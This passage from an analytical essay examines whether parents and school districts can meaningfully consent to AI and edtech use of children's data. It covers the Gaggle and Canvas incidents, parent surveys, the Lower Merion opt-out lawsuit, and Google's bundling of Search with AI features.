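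A vendor's collapse also complicates consent. The district can end the contract, but by then the company may have no staff to delete student data, and a bankruptcy court has to consider creditors who want to sell whatever is valuable. A district is safer if its contract requires deletion at regular intervals while the company is still solvent.

### Gaggle and the exposed student documents

Gaggle sells monitoring software that uses AI to scan what students write and store in their school accounts. Some officials credit it with helping them reach students in danger. The software has to copy private writing to do this, and those copies can reach the wrong people.

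Reporters from The Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its surveillance software, and the district gave them access to almost 3,500 student documents without removing names. The reporters wrote in March 2025 that students had discussed depression, suicide and bullying in the documents, some of which were poems or role-play conversations with AI chatbots. The district apologized but defended the monitoring as necessary.

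FERPA would ordinarily have required the district to get parents' consent before giving such records to a journalist. The district apparently hadn't noticed that its reply included a teenager's poem.

False alarms are a more routine problem. In Lawrence, Kansas, the Associated Press found that Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them not to be real problems. The software flagged photographs from an art class as nudity, although the students said nobody in them was naked. A group of current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, arguing that the monitoring violated their constitutional rights. Because the district is a public body, they avoid the difficulty that defeated the constitutional claims against PowerSchool, a private company, in the Chicago case.

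Software with a high rate of false alarms may still be useful. A school might reasonably accept two mistaken alerts for each child the software helps. But students may stop writing honestly if they know that an adult may read their personal essays, and a count of alerts doesn't measure that effect.

### Breaches in 2026

The largest school data breaches reported in 2026 hit a learning platform, a testing company and a supplier of administrative software, not AI tutors or chatbots.

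In May, hackers attacked Instructure's learning platform, Canvas. The company said on May 2 that it had contained the problem and on May 6 that it had resolved it, according to the law firm Reed Smith. On May 7, a ransom demand appeared on the Canvas login page, and Instructure took the platform offline while many students were taking final exams (Krebs on Security, 2026). The group responsible, ShinyHunters, claimed to have data on 275 million people at nearly 9,000 schools. Instructure had not verified that figure when *Canvas Breach May Put 275M Users, 9,000 Schools at Risk* was published (Ticong, 2026).

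The exposed data apparently included names, email addresses, student ID numbers and messages between users. Instructure found no sign that the hackers had taken passwords or birth dates. The exposed data is less useful for identity theft than the data PowerSchool lost. But a message to a teacher can explain why a student missed a week of school, and that information can't be changed after a breach the way a password can.

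Instructure reached an agreement with the hackers, who returned the data and supplied "shred logs" as evidence that they had destroyed their copies. The company did not disclose whether it had paid them. The Associated Press's *Deal Reached With Hackers to Delete Data* (2026) reports that Instructure admitted it could not be certain the data was gone. It had good reason for doubt, given PowerSchool's experience a year earlier. The dozen or so suits filed against Instructure in Utah that month presumably concern this attack.

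In October, news emerged that hackers had stolen data on millions of current and former California public school students from Educational Testing Service, which helps run the state's tests (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026, *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach*). The state requires those tests, so families had not chosen the company and few could have avoided it.

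The reported size of an August breach at Frontline Education was still growing in November. Arghire (2026), in *Frontline Education Data Breach Impacts Over 1.3 Million*, put the number of people affected at over 1.3 million and reported that hackers had used a flaw in another company's software. Less than a week later, on November 9, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Over 3 Million People Hit by Frontline Education Data Breach* that Frontline had told Indiana regulators of more than 3 million affected students and staff.

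### Which conditions of consent failed

The six conditions for proxy consent are authority, loyalty, information, voluntariness, limited scope and revocability. These incidents violated different conditions, and asking parents for consent would have helped in only some cases.

| Incident | What went wrong | Conditions that failed | Would asking parents have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerSchool | Theft through a support login | Information, where boards hadn't checked the safeguards; authority, for Newfoundland's health numbers | No |
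| Illuminate | Theft of unencrypted backups, some of them years out of date | Information and revocability | No |
| AllHere | Alleged sharing of student details with other companies | Information and scope, if the claims are true; loyalty is an open question | Only for families who refused |
| Gaggle | District released private documents; frequent false alarms | Scope and voluntariness | Only for families who refused |
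| Canvas | Theft of messages and account details | Revocability, once the data was stolen | No |

The thefts from PowerSchool, Illuminate and Canvas were security failures. The hackers would have taken the same files even if every parent had signed a consent form. Refusing consent would have protected a child only if the school could manage without the product for that child, which is unrealistic for a student register. Parents would also have relied on the same false assurances that misled the districts. Encryption, prompt deletion and disabling old logins would have protected these children far more than asking their parents for consent.

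Other practices lacked permission from anyone entitled to give it. Illuminate kept records after its contracts required it to delete them. Newfoundland's education department collected health numbers without legal authority, and Vancouver released student documents that no parent had agreed to share. If Whiteley's account is right, AllHere also sent data to places that Los Angeles had ruled out. Parental consent to the original product would not have made any of these practices legitimate, and the children needed someone to enforce the limits that already existed.

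These cases weaken the argument that districts should make the decision because they have the expertise to vet vendors. Many districts didn't use that expertise, or couldn't see what mattered. But parents would have known even less, so the cases support outside inspection more than individual consent.

### Incidents that never become public

Incident records include only what someone discovered and disclosed. Illuminate's hacker might have stayed in its systems longer if the websites had kept working, and someone used PowerSchool's stolen login for weeks in the summer without anyone raising an alarm. More than half of schools and districts had a cybersecurity incident in the past year (Merod, 2026, *Cybersecurity incidents hit over 50% of schools and districts in past year*), and most of these were probably too small to make the news. Large vendors may also be overrepresented in these records,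 because a theft from thousands of districts is hard to conceal.

Evidence that companies have wrongly used student data to train AI is much scarcer than evidence of breaches. This may be partly because such misuse happens less often, since vendors risk losing contracts and facing regulators, but it would also be much harder to notice. Extortionists have to reveal a theft to get paid, and state laws generally require companies to report it. If an engineer copies old transcripts into a training set, the originals stay where they were, nobody demands a ransom, and no general law requires the company to tell families.

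The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such training is rare. Even the claims about AllHere, which concerned data in prompts rather than training, became public only because an engineer who had worked on the system talked to a reporter.

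## What families know and whether they can refuse

Parents can refuse a school's AI product only if they know about it, and surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many don't. Even when parents know, the school may not let them refuse. A district that wants to turn down a company's AI may have to give up something else it needs.

### What schools have told parents

Many parents don't know that schools use monitoring software. Between June and August 2025, Laird and colleagues surveyed 1,018 parents and 806 teachers of students in grades 6 to 12, along with 1,030 high school students. While 89% of teachers and 87% of students said their school tracked what students did online, 50% of parents said their child's school did. Another 25% of parents said it didn't, and 25% weren't sure. Students may know because they or a friend have been caught, while parents rarely see the software working.

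In the same survey, about 20% of parents said their child's school had asked for their input on using AI. Parents who often used AI were more likely to say so, perhaps because schools consult people who already take an interest. No more than 21% of parents had received information on any one of the three topics they most wanted schools to explain, which included how the school would protect students' privacy when using AI.

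The National Parents Union (2026), an advocacy group, got somewhat higher figures when it polled 1,511 parents of public school students in February. Of these parents, 37% said their child's school had provided information about its AI policies that school year, and 47% said it had not. Only 30% said the school had sought parents' views on AI tools, while 57% said it had not. The rise from 20% to 30% may not be a trend, because this poll included parents of younger children and drew respondents from an online panel without random sampling.

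Many families are also unsure of the rules for students' use of AI. In November 2025, researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed a nationally representative sample of over 1,000 adults, about two-thirds of them parents and the rest other relatives living with a child. Their article on psychoftech, *Schools Are Banning AI. Students Are Using It Anyway*, reports that 55% were unsure what their child's school allowed. CRPE's *AI is moving fast but school responses and parent opinions are not* (2025) reports that an earlier survey from the same university found little change between 2024 and 2025.

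In the November survey, 9% of parents thought their teenager regularly used AI for schoolwork, while 26% of the teenagers said they used it several times a week or daily. Teenagers at schools that banned AI used it as much as those at other schools. A parent who keeps a child off the school's AI may therefore just end up moving the child to a personal account, where the terms may give the company more freedom to train on the child's data.

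Fewer surveys have asked what parents know about data. Education Week (2026) reported on a survey of mothers in which 39% said they didn't know that technology tools collected their children's data or didn't understand how the tracking worked. One in five felt confident that they understood how AI tools could threaten privacy and that they could keep their child's data safe. The share who actually could may be lower, since the mothers were rating their own knowledge. Utah's auditors had to record network traffic to find out what school apps collected, which few mothers can do.

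### What parents say they want

Most parents want schools to tell them more. The National Parents Union (2026) polled 1,527 parents between May 28 and June 1 and found that 88% thought schools should tell parents if their child will use AI, and 87% wanted to know if the school would share their child's information or assignments with AI. In Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a July poll commissioned by IBM, 77% of 1,029 parents said they should be involved in how schools teach their children about AI. Only 20% said they had clear guidance on how schools were doing it.

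Parents and teachers disagree more about refusal. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 72% of parents and 43% of teachers agreed that parents should be able to opt their child out of AI tools before a class uses them. The gap is understandable, since teachers would have to prepare something else for the children who opted out. The surveys mostly ask whether parents should have a choice, not whether a school has ever offered them one.

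In February, the National Parents Union also asked parents how involved they wanted to be in decisions about AI at their child's school. Only 16% preferred to leave the decisions to the school. Another 40% wanted to take part and felt they knew enough, and 39% wanted to but needed more information. These answers make it hard to argue that parents who say nothing are happy for the district to decide. But reading forty privacy policies takes weeks, and many of the parents who said they wanted to be involved might never return a form.

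The wording of a question can also change the result. *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that 75% of 2,000 parents supported a policy to pause the introduction of AI into schools and 25% opposed it. The institute, a think tank, commissioned the poll from YouGov in July. *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (Terry, 2026) reports that 56% wanted schools to block students' use of AI completely.

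Two months later, the National Parents Union found that 77% of parents wanted public schools to teach students to use AI tools effectively, as the journalist April Rubin reports in *Survey*. If both results held for the same parents, at least 52% would want both a pause on AI and lessons in using it. Some probably do, since a school can teach twelve-year-olds about chatbots without giving them accounts. But both organizations have a position to promote. The parents' union presents its results under the slogan "Protect and prepare", while the institute argues that parents don't want classrooms to become laboratories.

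Two polls found that most parents want limits on the use of children's data. National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026) reports that 86% of parents wanted technology companies banned from harvesting children's data. "Harvesting" is a loaded word, but Education Week reports that nearly seven in ten parents also opposed giving AI software access to students' grades, assessment data or other personal information when the 2025 PDK poll, an annual survey on public education, asked a more neutral question.

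Taken literally, that answer would rule out Owen's tutor, which needs his reading scores to choose a story. Some parents might answer differently if the question explained this. The questions also don't distinguish between running the service, improving the product and training a general-purpose model, so they can't show which of these uses parents object to. The answers do weaken the presumption in the FTC's guidance that a school has obtained parents' consent, because a school that has told parents nothing about its AI is very unlikely to have asked them to agree to it.

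### The Lower Merion lawsuit

On August 26, 2026, seven families sued the Lower Merion School District, near Philadelphia, for the right to keep their children off school computers. The case, Lev v. Lower Merion School District, is about school devices in general, such as Chromebooks and iPads, not only AI. According to *These Parents Want to Opt Their Kids Out of Ed Tech* (Walsh, 2026), it appears to be one of the first broad legal challenges to school technology programs.

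The district, which has 8,600 students, used to have an opt-out policy. The lead plaintiff, a cardiology professor named Yair Lev, used it last year to take his son off the iPad a few weeks into kindergarten. The boy got other assignments. Lev says his son's favorite part of the day became doing complicated maths problems by hand while his classmates were on their iPads.

During the same school year, other parents formed a group called Pencils Over Pixels, which wanted the district to use technology only with children whose parents had opted in. The lawsuit alleges that the superintendent, Frank Ranelli, decided by March or April to start working to repeal the opt-out policy and began refusing opt-out requests while it was still in force. In April, Ranelli told a school board committee that the district did not give parents an opportunity to opt out. The board repealed the policy in June.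 One member said the policy was never meant to give families a broad right to refuse school devices.

In August, the board adopted a policy requiring supervision whenever students use school devices. Some supporters said this gave the protesting parents much of what they wanted. The families reply that the district has never managed to supervise the devices properly. One father, James Hausman, has moved his son to a private school. According to the lawsuit, the boy had used his school computer for YouTube, online poker and horror games, although Hausman doesn't allow him a smartphone or social media.

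The families argue that the Fourteenth Amendment protects their right to direct their children's upbringing and education. The Supreme Court has recognized this right since the 1920s under a doctrine called substantive due process, although the amendment doesn't mention it. The families object to how the school teaches, and say they want to protect their children's health, safety and privacy, not control the curriculum. This framing is sensible because federal courts have generally rejected parents' attempts to remove books or courses.

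The district denies violating the families' rights and says it will respond further in court. It has pointed out that some of the parents no longer have children in its schools. Those parents may find it harder to get a court order about school devices, though they could argue that the devices are the reason they left.

Much depends on which legal test the judge applies. Andrew Liddell, an EdTech Law Center lawyer representing the families, argues that because the right is fundamental, the district must show a compelling interest in refusing opt-outs. He doubts the district has one if children spend the day shopping and chatting with AI chatbots. David Rubin, whose firm represents 115 New Jersey school districts, expects the courts to uphold a board's policy unless it breaks a specific law or doesn't rationally serve a legitimate purpose. Almost any technology program would pass that test.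 Rubin doesn't think the families' theory is very likely to succeed, and he doubts judges will want to settle a heated debate about the safety of school technology.

Rena Lindevaldsen, a law professor at Liberty University, would like the Supreme Court to side with the parents and thinks schools could accommodate them. But Lindevaldsen calls the claim novel and isn't sure the justices are ready to accept it. Since even a supporter has these doubts, the parents probably face a difficult case.

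### Two Supreme Court decisions on parents' rights

The families' lawyers have some reason for hope, because parents won two recent school cases at the Supreme Court. In Mahmoud v. Taylor (2025), the Court ruled that the First Amendment's protection of religious exercise gave parents with religious objections a right to have their children excused from lessons using storybooks with LGBTQ+ themes. A parent who objects to an AI tutor because it records her son's voice usually has no religious reason, so Mahmoud doesn't directly help her.

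Mirabelli v. Bonta, decided in March 2026, is closer in one respect. It reinstated a lower court's decision that California parents have a constitutional right to know when their child socially transitions or expresses gender nonconformity at school. Some of the parents relied on the Fourteenth Amendment rather than religion. The Court wrote that parents, not the state, have "primary authority" over their children's upbringing and education.

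Critics of an AI company could quote that sentence, but the case was about information, and a right to know what a school is doing with a child may not include a right to stop it. According to Lindevaldsen, the decision also rested partly on the parents' concerns about their children's mental health. The ruling came on the Court's emergency docket, where the justices usually decide without full briefing and argument, so its reasoning may be a weaker guide to new kinds of cases.

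Mirabelli might be more useful to a parent who only wants to be told about the software. If parents have a constitutional right to learn about a child's gender identity at school, they could argue that they should also learn when software labels the child suicidal or dyslexic. A court could answer that a vendor's guess about a reading difficulty matters much less to a family than gender identity does. Neither case decided anything about vendors or data.

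A victory in Lower Merion would let parents refuse the device, but not choose which uses of their child's data to allow. A child who doesn't use a device produces no recordings or telemetry on it, so refusing it prevents all three uses at once. A parent who likes the reading tutor but objects to AI training on the data would have to give up the tutor. The district's refusals could still help the Lower Merion families in a case like the one against IXL, as evidence that they couldn't avoid the software.

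### The practical case against individual opt-outs

School officials' main objection to opt-outs is the work they create. Rubin told Walsh that teachers would have to give excused students other assignments and keep them current with the curriculum. In her dissent in Mahmoud, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that notice and opt-outs for every lesson that might touch on a parent's religious beliefs would impose "impossible administrative burdens". Many districts also believe that technology's educational benefits far outweigh any harm, so they think a child who opts out would miss out.

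If one family in Owen's class refused the tutor, the teacher could find that child a book and listen to him read for a few minutes. If eight families refused, she would be running two reading lessons at once, and the tutor would no longer save her any time. The teacher's burden therefore grows as more parents object, which is also when their objections deserve the most attention.

Opt-outs can also be unfair. Parents with time to follow school board meetings will use opt-outs, while a mother who works nights may never learn that they exist. A rule that protects every child avoids this problem. Rubin reports that some districts his firm represents won't let individual families opt out but are reconsidering their technology policies for all students in response to parents' complaints.

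These are good reasons for a school to limit opt-outs, but they don't show that opt-outs are impossible. Lower Merion gave Lev's son other work for months. Districts that refuse broad opt-outs already adapt their requirements for some children, such as those whose special education plans call for it. The amount of extra work for the school also depends on what the parent refuses, since refusing only the use of a child's data to train models leaves the lesson unchanged.

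### The limits in New York and Los Angeles

A district can refuse for every child at once, as the two largest districts did in September 2026. News reports describe both policies as one-year moratoriums on student use of generative AI, but the policies cover different grades. According to the Institute for Family Studies, New York banned AI in kindergarten through eighth grade for the 2026-27 school year and limited daily screen time in those grades. It also blocked companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, in every grade. High school students there can therefore still use other AI tools if their schools allow it.

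Los Angeles announced its policy two days later and prohibited student use in all grades. It also restricted some AI features in Google Classroom, the software teachers use to assign and collect work. At the start of the school year, the district had turned off Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of search, on students' devices but kept it available to staff (ABC News).

Neither policy would necessarily stop a vendor from receiving Owen's voice. A ban on generative AI would remove the tutor's chat window, where he typed the sentence about his father and the dog. But it might not cover the speech recognition used when he reads aloud, since New Mexico's education department defended Amira, a similar product, by saying it wasn't generative AI.

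Parents and teachers both pushed for these limits. In a May speech, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools. The AFT says that Los Angeles and New York City have since adopted similar frameworks. A district is therefore responding to several groups whether it restricts AI or buys it, and some parents will disagree with either decision.

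### Google's condition for using Search

In early November, Google announced new rules for school accounts. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) describes an "on/off" switch for AI, which Google says is meant to give schools more control. *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Google will turn off its AI tools by default for students in kindergarten through 12th grade. Google counts its search engine as one of these tools. If an administrator turns Search on, the school must accept its AI features.

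The default is better for families than many earlier defaults because a district that does nothing gets no AI. However, students lose a search engine that schools have relied on for years.

Google says it can't take AI out of its search products, which may be true in the sense that AI helps interpret queries and rank results. But most critics worry about the text that AI writes for children to read, and Los Angeles was able to switch off AI summaries in Google searches on its devices in November. It isn't clear whether a district could still do this under the new rules. If it can't, the reason seems to be more a product choice than a technical limit.

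Jack Kelanic, the Los Angeles district's chief information officer, told a school board committee that the change embedded AI more deeply in Google's education products. He added, to applause, that the district is not bound to Google if officials decide the changes conflict with its priorities. Other schools are also considering different search providers.

The announcement drew criticism from parents, lawmakers and Google's own employees. On December 1, dozens of members of Congress published a letter asking the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate. They alleged that Google was using its dominance in search to "coerce schools" into adopting its AI tutoring and other classroom features ahead of competitors' products. Chris Mufarrige, who runs consumer protection at the FTC, told senators the same day that the agency was taking the issue "very, very seriously", but wouldn't say whether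 it had opened an investigation.

### The December lawsuit against Google

Also on December 1, parents from eight states filed a proposed class action in the federal court in Marshall, Texas. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) names Google, its parent company Alphabet and its AI laboratory DeepMind as defendants. Tech Justice Law and the EdTech Law Center, which also represents the Lower Merion families, are two of the four legal groups behind the suit. The parents allege that Google sold schools defective products and used its monopoly position in education to force AI on them.

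The parents are not seeking damages. According to Claims Journal, they want a court order requiring Google either to remove Gemini from its education products or to let schools and parents control whether students interact with AI. Removing Gemini would protect every child but would also take it away from districts that want it. Letting schools and parents control its use would restore the districts' choice and could give parents a choice that most of them have never had.

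Google responded that it designs its tools to support classroom learning, not to maximize screen time or engagement. It said schools can manage access, set digital curfews and combat distractions, and that it would review the claims. Those controls are useful, but they don't address the complaint that a school can't turn on Search without the AI.

One of the mothers told a reporter that she had tried to keep her son away from screens but bought him a Chromebook so he could do his homework online. She now tries to stop him from relying on AI, and worries about how having to monitor every keystroke would affect their relationship. Her experience shows how a school's choice of software can affect family life at home. The case was only days old in early December, and no judge had ruled on it.

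### How freely a district can choose

Voluntariness is one of the six conditions for proxy consent, and it is unclear whether schools consent voluntarily under Google's rule. Philosophers often distinguish a threat from an offer by asking whether the person who refuses ends up worse off than before. By this test the rule resembles a threat, because schools that refuse AI lose a search engine they already had. Google could answer that it owes nobody a search engine, and that a company isn't threatening customers when it changes a product they preferred as it was. This answer would be stronger if schools could easily replace everything they get from Google.

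Search is fairly easy to replace, since students can use another search engine even if some find it worse. The laptops, classroom software and years of stored documents are much harder to move, and a district that depends on them has less power to bargain over any one part. Los Angeles can expect Google to notice if it threatens to leave, but Lower Merion, with 8,600 students, probably can't.

Competition helps by giving districts an alternative supplier of AI products. The standard that Microsoft signed with the teachers' union offers districts an enforceable ban on training with student data. But that standard excludes general-purpose search, and changing suppliers would not guarantee a search engine without AI. Switching would also cost money that a district might prefer to spend on teachers.

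A district that turns on Search under these rules still makes a choice, so its consent has some value. When a district could decide about search and AI summaries separately, agreeing to the summaries suggested that somebody thought they were good for children. Under the new rule, agreeing to them may now mean only that students needed to look things up. A proxy that can't decline one part of a bundle has less room to act on a child's interests, even if it studies the product carefully.

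Accepting the bundle of features doesn't by itself authorize Google to train models on what students type. Google's terms for schools prohibit that unless the customer gives permission. But the features can increase the amount of personal data that needs protection under those terms, because a chatbot can prompt a child to write about a family problem when an ordinary list of links might not.

Families have even less choice than districts. If Owen's district turned on Search, his mother couldn't decline the AI features for him unless the school offered a separate setting or let him do his research another way. If it followed Los Angeles and turned off AI for everyone, she couldn't get the tutor's chat back, even if he had been reading more because of it. She could ask the board to reconsider when the year was over.
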